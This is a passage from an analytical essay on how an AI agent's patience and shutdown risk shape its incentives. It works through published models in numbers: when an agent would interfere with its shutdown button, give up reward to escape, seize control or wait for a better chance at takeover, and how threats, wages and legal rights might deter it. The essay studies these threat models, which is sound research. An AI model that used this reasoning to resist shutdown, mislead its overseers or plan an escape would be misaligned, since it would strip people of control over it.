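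One of several readers who questioned the essay's assumptions objected that a system has choices besides takeover and waiting. It could trade with people, seek legal rights or argue publicly for its values, and its writings might still have influence after its developers deleted it. The essay's author thought this sensible, and agreed that a takeover is much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed. The objection also weakens the case for urgency, because the system could still influence events after its shutdown.

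Another reader doubted that AI systems would have fixed goals. A system without them would not fear retraining and so would not rebel early to avoid it. The essay allows that a system might accept a small change to its goal in exchange for greater abilities. But once a large change is half done, the remaining half also looks small, so a system that accepted each step could end up with a goal it would have rejected at the start.

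Readers also disagreed about whether early systems would reason this carefully. One expected some systems to break out too soon and others to wait too long. A second replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational. A third answered that such a system might understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because training had not selected for that skill. The feedback argument also depends on this skill, because an agent that misjudges its own future will not respond to safety as the formula predicts.

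### Patience that comes from surviving

An agent that is unsure of its hazard can grow more patient just by surviving. Peter Sozou worked out in 1998 how such an agent discounts the future, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues applied his result to reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019).

If the agent's hazard is λ, its chance of lasting until time t is exp(−λt). Since it doesn't know λ, it has to average this chance over all the values that λ might have. Sozou supposed that the agent's initial beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are more likely than high ones. The average is

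S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) × exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have often found in people and animals. The discount curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. After surviving until t, the agent expects a hazard of −S′(t)/S(t) = k/(1 + kt).

The table shows the effect for k = 10% and ρ = 1%. The last column gives the value for an agent that knows its hazard for certain.

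| Years survived | Expected hazard per year | Value of carrying on (years of reward) | Value if the hazard is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5% | 29.9 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 41.9 | 28.6 |
| 90 | 1% | 59.6 | 50 |

After 30 years the agent values continuing about twice as much as it did at the start, though its true hazard has never changed. Uncertainty also raises the value at every stage, because the agent gives some weight to the possibility that it is almost perfectly safe. If the agent had no time preference, that possibility would make the value infinite. Schultheis and colleagues proved this for a steady positive reward whenever the parameter α₀ of the agent's initial beliefs is 1 or less. Sozou's distribution has α₀ = 1.

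An agent that starts out fairly sure of its hazard learns much less from surviving. If α₀ is 10 and β₀ is 100, the expected hazard also starts at 10%, but surviving ten years lowers it only to 9.1%.

Fedus and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a stranger who offers someone $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would distrust the promise and take the $1 million today. Offered $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would choose the larger sum, because a promise that has held for a year probably won't fail the next day. An agent that discounts this way because it is uncertain about its own hazard can become more patient without having to abandon its plans. Surviving until time t divides the weights of all later dates by the same number, S(t), so the agent ranks rewards on those dates as it did before. Its greater patience shows only when it faces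 a new choice, such as one between a reward now and a larger one in a year.

Hyperbolic discounting alone doesn't make a program more patient over time. Fedus and colleagues built learning programs that estimate the value of each action under many discount factors and combine the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. As Schultheis and colleagues point out, these programs follow a fixed policy, so they make the same choice in the same situation however long they have survived. The version by Schultheis and colleagues takes elapsed time into account, so its choices can change.

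Patience that comes from learning should grow gradually as an agent survives, and more slowly as the agent becomes surer of its hazard. If the feedback loop is at work, patience should also rise when the agent makes itself safer. A group of agents can appear to become more patient even though none of its members changes. If each agent knows its own hazard, those in the greatest danger are the most impatient and tend to disappear first, which raises the group's average patience.

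### Attitudes to risk over the length of life

People's risk of death seems too low to explain most of their year-to-year discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers observe in people and animals. If time preference and hazard add together, a safer life should hardly lengthen a person's horizon. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) offers an alternative in which mortality can have a much larger effect.

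Unlike Yaari's standard model, Bommier's has no pure time preference. It adds up the satisfaction of all years equally and then applies a function φ to the total:

U = φ( ∫₀ᵀ u(c(t)) dt ),

where T is the length of life and u(c(t)) is the satisfaction from consumption at time t. If φ is concave, each addition to the lifetime total matters less than the one before. Someone with such preferences would rather have 40 more years for certain than an even chance of 20 or 60.

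A person like this has an extra reason to enjoy more of what they have early on, because doing so partly insures them against the worst outcome, a life that is both short and poor. Bommier proved that their discount rate is higher than their hazard and rises with their risk aversion. He also showed that, as long as mortality doesn't change, the model can match any standard consumer whose time preference is zero or more, as closely as one likes. The two models can therefore be told apart only by comparing people who face different mortality.

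In the simplest case, the hazard h and the reward u are constant and φ(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a, where a measures aversion to risk. The effective discount rate is then h + au. Making the agent safer lowers h but leaves au, which takes the place of ρ, so even an agent with no pure time preference can have a ceiling on its horizon.

The models differ when present and later dangers change separately. Suppose h and au are both 5%, and ρ is 5% in the standard model.

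| Change in the hazard | Present discount rate, standard model | Present discount rate, Bommier's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Halved now, unchanged later | 7.5% | 5% |
| Unchanged now, halved later | 10% | 15% |
| Halved now and later | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The third row is the hardest case for the feedback argument. If later dangers decrease, the agent can expect a longer future, so it has more to lose by dying now and more reason to secure some results first. An agent that had arranged protection for next year could become more impatient until the protection arrived, and it would have more reason to guard against dying in the meantime. Step 4 would still hold for this agent, but the effect in step 3 would temporarily reverse.

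Bommier illustrated the difference with American mortality rates. He supposed that people aged 30 in 1937 had a discount rate of 4% a year and calculated what it would have been under the mortality of later years. In the standard model, the rate fell to 3.75% by 1960 and barely changed after that. In two versions of his own model, it fell by 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points by 1960, about seven to eight times as much, because mortality at age 30 had dropped sharply. From 1960 to 2000, the rate in his model trended slightly upwards. Mortality at 30 declined only a little in those years, while life expectancy continued to rise.

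These figures come from the model, not from measurements of how people's patience changed. Bommier did cite two studies of Americans, one of households and one of military servicemen, in which less educated and poorer people discounted more steeply. The differences in discounting were much larger than the differences in mortality, as his model predicts and the standard model does not. But poverty could also explain them. Tannira and Bettencourt show that people close to subsistence can hardly put off consumption, so they appear to have a very high discount rate even if their underlying time preference is ordinary.

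How a hazard affects an artificial agent's impatience depends on how the agent's goal values total reward. If the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, as most reinforcement learning programs do, φ is linear and the hazard adds to its discount rate. If each further success matters less to it than the last, φ is concave, and protection that it expects but does not yet have can make it more impatient.

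## How patience strengthens the motive to avoid shutdown

The formula V = uT implies that an agent with a longer horizon has more to lose by stopping, but only if running is worth more to the agent than being off. AI safety researchers have tried to prove that most goals meet this condition, and to work out what a patient agent would give up to avoid shutdown.

### Shutdown as a loss of options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each, set by a reward function. They represented shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. This state has its own reward, large or small, which the agent receives forever. Whether the agent should avoid shutdown therefore depends on its reward function.

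To work out what most reward functions favour, Turner and colleagues grouped them into families, each containing every way of shuffling one set of rewards among the states. They considered agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent can reach and stay in at least one state other than the terminal one, at least as many reward functions in each family favour avoiding the terminal state as favour ending up in it. This is because the highest reward could be in any state, and an agent that has shut down can no longer reach the others. In the video game Pac-Man, going left at a certain moment means immediate death, while other directions keep thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

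A discount factor γ of 1 corresponds to averaging reward over an unlimited future, which ignores anything temporary. An agent with a γ of 0 considers only the next state, so if rewards are random, the off state is as likely as any other next state to be the best.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or stay on, in which case it spends one step in a corridor and then settles in the best of nine states. Each of the eleven rewards is a random number between 0 and 1. Patience favors staying on because the nine options come later. With a discount factor of γ, the chance that switching off is the better choice is 0.5 − 0.4γ, which is 50% for an agent with no interest in the future, 30% at a γ of 0.5, 14% at 0.9 and 10% at 1.

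Turner and colleagues proved their result about optimal choices only for a γ of exactly 1. For values just below 1, they proved a weaker result about power, which they defined as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that increases power when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the matching result about optimal choices to future work.

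Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us and treats them as drawn at random, with no possible world more likely than another to satisfy the agent. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is survival. When there are more than two acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose outcome it can predict. That needn't favour survival, since a highly disruptive agent might find the outcome easier to predict if it ended its own life. Gallow concludes that we should think the agent no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival.

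Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, and the corridor example depends on such a bias. If the corridor led to one state instead of nine, switching off would be the better choice half the time, however patient the agent was. The bias favours survival only when survival brings a range of later options and the agent is patient enough to care about them. Gallow warns that keeping choices open is not the same as protecting one's life, though the two can coincide.

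Clark (2026) replies in *The Veto Variable* that no survey of possible goals is needed, because an agent that stops too early will achieve less of any goal that takes time. Clark concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The feedback argument also starts from an agent that does better by continuing to run, so Gallow's result affects how many agents the argument covers but not how it works in them.

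### Goals learned in training

An AI system's goals aren't random, but training may not fully determine them. A program trained on the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, kept running to the end when the coin was somewhere else. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether a trained agent would avoid shutdown. They assumed that the agent learns one of the goals that fit its behaviour in training, with each goal equally likely. It then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or move on to states it never visited in training.

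Their proof works by swapping rewards between states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they let the agent collect the reward for shutdown only once, which favours staying on. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent can then collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer the best choice. The new goal fits the training just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training. If n states allow such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

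The swap works only if the agent doesn't discount too steeply. The visits it expects to make to the other state, each discounted for delay, must add up to more than one. For a state that is d steps away and in which the agent can then stay, the condition is

γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ) > 1.

At a γ of 0.5, only states one step away qualify. If there is one suitable state at each distance, at least 50% of goals then favour avoiding shutdown. At 0.9, states up to 22 steps away qualify, and the share is at least 95.7%. At 0.99, states up to 459 steps away qualify, and the share is at least 99.8%. For an agent with no time preference, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 when its hazard falls from 10% to 1% per step. The safer agent has many more distant states to stay on for, but most of its possible goals already favoured staying on.

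In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake will probably not steal it, even if they have never seen one before, because they have learned not to steal. Thorstad argues that AI systems also apply what they learn to new situations, so a system trained to honour requests would probably honour a new request to shut down.

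The guaranteed share depends heavily on this assumption. If training made each goal that favours shutdown 100 times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the share would fall from 95.7% to 18% at a γ of 0.9, and from 99.8% to 82% at 0.99. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption among the simplifications they hope later work will relax. Thorstad accepts the related concern that current training may include too few shutdown requests for systems to learn from.

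### What a patient agent will give up

A preference for staying on is harmless if the agent would give up nothing to act on it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about when an agent will interfere with a shutdown button and what it will sacrifice to do so. Each applies to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions and doesn't rely on counting goals.

In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. Interfering has no downside beyond its effect on the chance of a press. If the agent prefers one outcome, it will then try to prevent or cause a press accordingly. The conditions are mostly mild. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead, prefer a higher chance of getting what it prefers, and not mind the act of interfering itself.

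The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. It assumes that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the length of its life is fixed. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It must then prefer a long life with three facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with one fact. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Since there are six possible short lives and six long ones, the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

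The Third Theorem deals with cost and patience. Thornley's fact-finder again shows how it works.

1. The agent is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first.
2. It doesn't care about an extra step of life in which it finds nothing. Finding 50 facts and then shutting down is as good as finding 50, running for one more step without finding any, and then shutting down.
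3. It therefore prefers a life in which it finds nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to a life in which it finds 50 facts and then shuts down.

The more patient the agent is, the more facts it would give up now to still be running at the second step. If it multiplies each fact at that step by its discount factor γ, it would give up as many as 50 facts at a γ of 0.5, 90 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

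The theorem doesn't depend on the second step of this example. If an agent preferred the shorter life, patience would make it willing to sacrifice something for an earlier press. Patience therefore strengthens the motive to control the button, whether the agent wants it pressed earlier or later. The theorem also compares outcomes, not the methods of reaching them. Thornley infers that the agent would spend resources on interfering, but it can do so only if it has a method that requires no greater sacrifice than it is willing to make.

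Developers could try to limit how much an agent will sacrifice to control its shutdown button by making the agent impatient. Thornley finds the idea promising, but points out that an agent that cares only about the next step can do very little useful work. A more patient agent can be more useful, but it will also give up more to control the button. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with the button always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

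Developers could instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, which would break one of the conditions of the First Theorem. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent trained not to block someone's path to the button might still mislead them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to interfere. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will sacrifice more to find a method that it doesn't dislike, or to act despite its dislike.

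Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could affect an AI system both because it is evidence that carrying on might do serious harm and because a system that respects people's wishes would mind defying them. To show that a system would cause a catastrophe despite an urgent request, one would have to argue that neither effect is strong enough to stop it. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an agent always do what people want, which is a much weaker claim.

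### The price of ending shutdown risk

The takeover model by Saklakov puts a number on what an agent would pay to remove the risk of shutdown altogether. If the agent earns one unit of reward per step, faces a probability p of shutdown at each step and cooperates, its expected reward is

1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it seizes control, it pays a one-off cost C and loses that step's reward, and its expected reward is then −C + γ/(1 − γ). Seizing control is better whenever C is below

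γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the agent's horizon after the takeover, measured in steps, minus the step the takeover used. The second is its horizon under the threat of shutdown. The agent would therefore give up at most as many steps of reward as its horizon gains, minus one. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the horizon grows from 50.25 steps to 100, so the agent would give up to 48.75 steps of reward.

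The last column of the table drops Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. It gives the lowest chance of success the agent would accept if making an attempt meant losing only one step and failing meant immediate shutdown. The risk of shutdown is 1% per step throughout.

| γ | Horizon under threat (steps) | Horizon after takeover (steps) | Largest cost worth paying (steps of reward) | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
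|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | – | – |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 20 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 908 | 9% |

At a γ of 0.9, the agent wouldn't seize control even if it was sure to succeed and C was zero, because it values the extra safety less than the step it would lose. Saklakov calculated the γ above which a takeover becomes worthwhile when the lost step is the only drawback. This threshold is (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p) and is about 0.91 when p is 1%. The most patient agent in the table would accept a loss of about ten times the reward it could expect from cooperating, or attempt a takeover with a 9% chance of success.

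The model also keeps p fixed, although people who saw a takeover coming would probably try to shut the agent down sooner. Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that a misaligned agent will avoid shutdown under almost any reward function, but their theorem supports this only for most reward functions. In the corridor example, one reward function in ten favours switching off even if the agent is perfectly patient.

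An agent in this model has a single goal and two options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that real agents have several goals and balance them. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So showing that power would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Gallow makes a similar point about what an agent would have to give up to gain power. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to become one.

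We can extend Saklakov's formula to test whether such scruples would hold as an agent became more patient. Suppose first that the agent dislikes defying people as much as a one-off loss of 100 steps of reward. That deters it at a γ of 0.99 but not at 0.999. Thornley's worry about weak aversions applies to this agent, since with a long enough horizon the reward from avoiding shutdown will outweigh any fixed penalty.

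The agent might instead care about the people who would live under its control, so that a takeover reduces the value of every later step. If the takeover has no other drawback, this reduction must be at least 49% to deter the agent when γ is 0.99, and at least 91% when γ is 0.999. A reduction of 100% would deter it at any level of patience, because the harm adds up over the same future as the gain. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest for agents that care about the lasting effects of their actions, and weaker for agents that only dislike disobeying.

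### A horizon that can change

In all these models the researcher chooses a fixed γ, but in the feedback argument the agent's effective discount factor rises as its survival becomes more secure.

Suppose an agent has no time preference, a 1% chance per step of being shut down and a 10% chance per step of a fatal hardware failure. The risk of hardware failure works like a γ of 0.9 in Saklakov's formula, so the agent has no reason to seize control. If more reliable hardware lowers that risk to 1%, the effective γ rises to 0.99, and the agent would give up as many as 48.75 steps of reward to escape shutdown. Neither its goal nor the chance of shutdown has changed, so an assessment that found the agent safe at the start could become out of date without any retraining. The agent wouldn't need to make the hardware more reliable itself, since developers have their own reasons to do so.

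The same change in γ, from 0.9 to 0.99, has much less effect on whether an agent prefers to stay on. In the corridor example, the chance that switching off is the better choice falls from 14% to just over 10%. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, with one suitable state at each distance, the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown rises by only about four percentage points. The loop would therefore mostly affect how much an agent will sacrifice to stay on, rather than whether it prefers to stay on.

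The loop also assumes that the agent keeps its goal while its horizon grows. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. The objection doesn't directly apply to survival, since an agent that lets someone switch it off still has its goal when it does so. If Southan and colleagues are right, a patient agent could have reason to resist shutdown but none to resist retraining, which would leave its developers a way to correct it.

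Gallow disagrees on this point because he finds that randomly chosen desires do favour their own preservation. Also, an agent that expects to be retrained next month still has its present goal today, and can consider what would best serve it. The further ahead the agent looks, the more it stands to lose from the retraining.

Finally, the agent has to start out patient enough. In the hardware example, the agent was impatient only because it was in danger, so greater safety could make it more patient. If its γ of 0.9 came from pure time preference instead, even perfect hardware would leave it below the 0.91 threshold, and it would never have reason to seize control. An agent whose impatience comes from danger can also remain in the short-horizon trap if it would have to make sacrifices for better hardware long before the benefit arrived.

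## What a more credible threat of shutdown does to an agent's incentives

If danger can keep an agent short-sighted, developers might try to control an AI system by making shutdown more credible, giving it good reason to expect that they would switch it off and that the switch would work. The effect depends on what the agent thinks would lead to shutdown. If it faces a standing risk that stays the same whatever it does, for example because its developers often replace their systems, its horizon shortens but it gains no reason to behave well. It does gain that reason from a conditional threat, which its operators will carry out only if it misbehaves, and this doesn't shorten its horizon as long as it complies.

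### Raising the standing risk

Saklakov's takeover model assumes a fixed probability p of shutdown at each step. The table shows what happens to an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 as p rises from 1% to 10%. The middle three columns are measured in steps of reward. The last column assumes that an escape attempt takes one step and that failure leads to immediate shutdown.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points | Largest cost worth paying to end the risk | Lowest acceptable chance of escape |
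|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 2.6 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 2% | 33.6 | 1.2 | 65.4 | 34% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 0.28 | 82.2 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 89.8 | 9% |

A small cut in the risk becomes about thirty times less valuable, because its value depends on the square of the horizon. Ending the risk becomes almost twice as valuable, because freedom is worth the same in every row while the future the agent gives up by trying to escape is worth less as the risk rises. A higher standing risk therefore discourages gradual self-protection and encourages complete escape, if that is possible.

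The discouragement is weaker for an agent that can plan a series of small cuts to its shutdown risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the first cut of 0.1 percentage points adds only 0.08 steps to the agent's horizon, but the last, from 0.1% to zero, adds 9. An agent that expected to get that far would count the later gains when deciding whether to begin.

The incentive to escape also depends on how quickly the agent can do it. Suppose the agent must prepare for 20 steps before it can escape, and is under threat of shutdown the whole time. At a risk of 1%, it would give up at most 32.6 steps of reward now for the chance to escape. At 10%, it would give up at most 8.9, because it probably won't last long enough to use that chance. The higher risk makes escape more attractive only if the preparation takes six steps or fewer. Developers who rely on a high standing risk therefore need to make sure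 that their system can't escape quickly.

Operators who fear an escape could also make one more likely by raising the risk of shutdown. Suppose that escape would require the agent to give up 60 steps of reward. At a 1% risk, escape is worth only 48.75 to the agent, so it complies. If the operators double the risk to 2%, escape is worth 65.4, and the agent has a reason to attempt it. Saklakov describes a related problem in a game between an AI system and a human authority who know each other's incentives. If the system would lose nothing by seizing control, the authority does best to shut it down first, so peace is unstable. A system that expected this would in effect face a higher risk of shutdown, and so have more reason to fight.

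### When a threat deters

Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, explains why a threat has to be conditional. Its deterrent value is proportional to the chance that the threatener will carry it out after a provocation, minus the chance that they will carry it out without one. If a developer shuts down 60% of misbehaving systems and 50% of well-behaved ones, misbehaving raises a system's risk of shutdown by only 10 percentage points. If the developer shuts down every system regardless of behavior, the threat deters nothing.

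What an agent stands to lose matters as well. Let q be the extra chance of shutdown that misbehaviour brings, V the value of the agent's future if it complies, and G the one-off gain from misbehaving. The threat deters the agent only if

q × V > G.

Suppose G is 5 steps of reward. An agent with a γ of 0.99 and a standing risk of 1% per step has a future worth 50.3 steps, so an extra 10% chance of shutdown is just enough to deter it. If the standing risk is 10%, its future is worth 9.2 steps, and the extra chance has to be about 55%. A lower γ has the same effect. An agent with a γ of 0.9 and a standing risk of 1% also has a future worth 9.2 steps, so it is equally hard to deter.

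Deterrence works better on patient agents, so anything that shortens an agent's horizon weakens the threat of shutdown. Developers who retired their systems at random to stop them from planning far ahead would also have to catch misbehaviour much more often to deter it.

Retirement on a fixed date has a milder version of this drawback. It gives an agent no reason to hurry, but the agent has less to lose as the date approaches. If an agent has five steps left and values every step equally, a 10% chance of early shutdown takes away half a step on average, so it deters only actions that gain the agent less than that.

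A purely conditional threat also removes the motive to escape for the sake of survival, because the agent can avoid shutdown by behaving well. If a well-behaved agent with a γ of 0.99 faces no other danger, complying is worth 100 steps of reward to it. Escaping is worth 99, because it uses up a step.

The agent might still want to escape in order to do things its operators forbid. If freedom raised its reward per step by 20%, it would attempt an escape with at least an 84% chance of success. If freedom raised its reward tenfold, a chance of about 10% would be enough. The threat therefore works best on systems that can already get most of what they want under human control.

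### Why restraint is hard to believe

A conditional threat includes a promise to leave the agent alone if it complies. As the political scientist Reid Pauly told Harvard's Belfer Center, "Stop or I'll shoot" implies that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. Myerson argues that weak countries tend to have more trouble convincing others that they will carry out their threats, while strong countries tend to have more trouble convincing others that they will hold back. Developers who can delete a system whenever they like are in the strong country's position. Their system has little reason to doubt that they could shut it down, but more reason to doubt that good behaviour would stop them.

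*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book on coercion, gives three reasons why even sincere promises of restraint can fail, and all three could apply to AI systems.

- Several demands may carry the same punishment, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. A system that obeys its operators but expects them to delete it for being out of date is in this position.
- Someone else may punish the target anyway. A developer's promise means less if a government or a new owner could order the shutdown.
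- A concession may reveal something that leads to further demands. A system that admits to having goals its developers did not intend gives them a reason to retrain or delete it.

Pauly's account of Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 resembles the bottom row of the table. The United States, which had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, was using an embargo to pressure it. When Japanese diplomats offered concessions, the Americans added further conditions. Japan's leaders concluded that the pressure would continue whatever they did, and chose a war they knew they might well lose. Pauly doesn't claim that this fully explains the decision, since the government was also militaristic and fanatical, but the case shows how people can come to prefer a desperate gamble to complying.

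### Giving AI systems something to lose

An agent's future is worth its reward per step multiplied by its horizon, so developers can strengthen a conditional threat of shutdown by raising either one. Several writers have proposed this for misaligned AI systems, which might otherwise get little of what they want under human control.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, which treats AI systems as property. A company that finds its system has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it. Such a system already expects the worst outcome, so further penalties can't deter it. They model the danger as a simple game. If people and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. A side that attacks an unsuspecting opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking,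 whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would work by itself. The right would benefit the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw it once that suited them. There also might not be enough value for both sides to gain. People who exploit an obedient AI would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting and keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. It does in Salib and Goldstein's example, but it would not if the payoffs were slightly different.

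They recommend giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then trade, and a system that broke the law could lose money or the right to do business. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Each side then has a selfish reason to keep the peace, provided it expects the other to do the same.

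This argument works only if the AI is patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. But if the AI's effective discount factor is 0.99 per round, even endless trade is worth only 300 to it. Trade beats a surprise attack only if the factor is above 0.9994, so an AI with no time preference would prefer trade only if its ongoing risk of shutdown were below 0.06% per round. The payoffs are only illustrative, and frequent trade makes the condition easier to meet. At an effective discount rate of 11% a year, trading about every two days would be enough.

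*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes paying AI systems a wage that they would lose if they rebelled and failed. The problem is how much to pay. If a system values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe to cooperate. The authors therefore suggest training systems to be risk-averse, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last. In their main example, the value of wealth w in dollars is

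1 − exp(−0.01w).

Suppose that such a system has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, that failure would leave it with nothing, and that it thinks there is a 51% chance people will pay what they promise. An offer with a present value of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. If it discounts later payments by 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. Payment only has to be more likely than a successful rebellion.

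A standing risk of shutdown raises the wage the system requires. Suppose the system also faces a 10% annual hazard of shutdown whatever it does, and shutdown would end its pay. If it cares only about the discounted total it actually receives, the wage has to rise to about $1.40 a day. Adding the hazard to its discount rate would suggest a wage of about 20 cents a day. The rest of the increase comes from its risk aversion, because it might be shut down before earning much. The wage is still small, but a single payment of $394 at the start would avoid the increase.

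*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an earlier proposal, considers systems too weak to take control by themselves, which might still help later systems to do so. Let C be the value to the system of the compensation it would receive if people stayed in control, T the value of a takeover by AI, w the chance that people stay in control even if it defects, and d the amount by which its cooperation would raise that chance. It cooperates if

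C × w > (T − C) × d.

If T is 100, C is 10 and w is 50%, the system cooperates as long as defecting would change the outcome by less than about 5.6 percentage points. A weak system may therefore accept modest compensation even if it would prefer a takeover. The proposal offers systems with short-term goals immediate payment, and systems with long-term goals payment after people have solved the alignment problem. It also includes an amnesty for systems that admit to being misaligned, which would address Pauly's point about concessions that invite punishment.

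### Waiting for a better chance

The main objection to these proposals is that a secure agent can safely wait. An AI system that trades peacefully with people may grow stronger until it no longer needs or fears them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights might only postpone a conflict, and that people would then face a more powerful opponent than they would have earlier.

A simple example shows how much the type of threat matters. Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward a year under human control, would earn 2 a year after a takeover, and discounts future reward at 1% a year. Its chance of a successful takeover starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year, and a failed attempt means shutdown. If it also faces a constant shutdown hazard of 10% a year until it takes over, it does best to wait 10 years before trying. An attempt would then have a 50% chance of success, but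 the system has only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

Now suppose its operators remove the standing risk of shutdown and threaten to shut the system down only if it rebels. The system waits the full 20 years, then rebels and is certain to succeed. The conditional threat makes peace last ten years longer, but people then lose control unless they have used the time to make a rebellion less likely to succeed.

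If people can keep a system's chance of success at or below 40%, the result reverses. The secure system never rebels, because a 40% chance of a future worth 200 units is worth less to it than the 100 units it gets by cooperating. The system under a standing hazard still rebels after eight years, because cooperation is worth only about 9 units to it. To deter that system, people would have to keep its chance of success below about 4.5%, compared with 50% for the secure one.

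Salib and Goldstein suggest several ways to lower the odds that an AI system could rebel successfully. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped a system gain power, since the violation itself might do no immediate harm. They also point out that an off-switch doesn't have to be perfect to deter a system, because even a moderate chance that it works makes rebellion less worthwhile.

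*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that small wages would add little to the power of systems that may already be running companies and advising governments. It also expects risk-averse systems to avoid the risky investments that could make them rich. But it accepts that a system almost certain of success would rebel, because no promise of payment could be more certain. The paper's hope is that people can pay earlier, weaker systems to help align later ones. A better record of keeping promises would also help, since a system that was 95% sure of its pay would need a much better chance of success before it rebelled than one that was 51% sure.

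## Designs that make agents accept shutdown, and what they do to the horizon

Threats and wages change what an agent can expect if it resists shutdown. Developers could instead try to build an agent whose goals give it no reason to resist. Researchers have proposed several such designs, with very different effects on the agent's horizon. An agent can accept shutdown while planning decades ahead, and a one-day horizon doesn't guarantee acceptance, since the agent may still resist being shut down that day.

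### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, adds a compensating term to an agent's utility when someone presses its shutdown button. The term equals the utility the agent expected from carrying on minus the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total utility either way, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a press.

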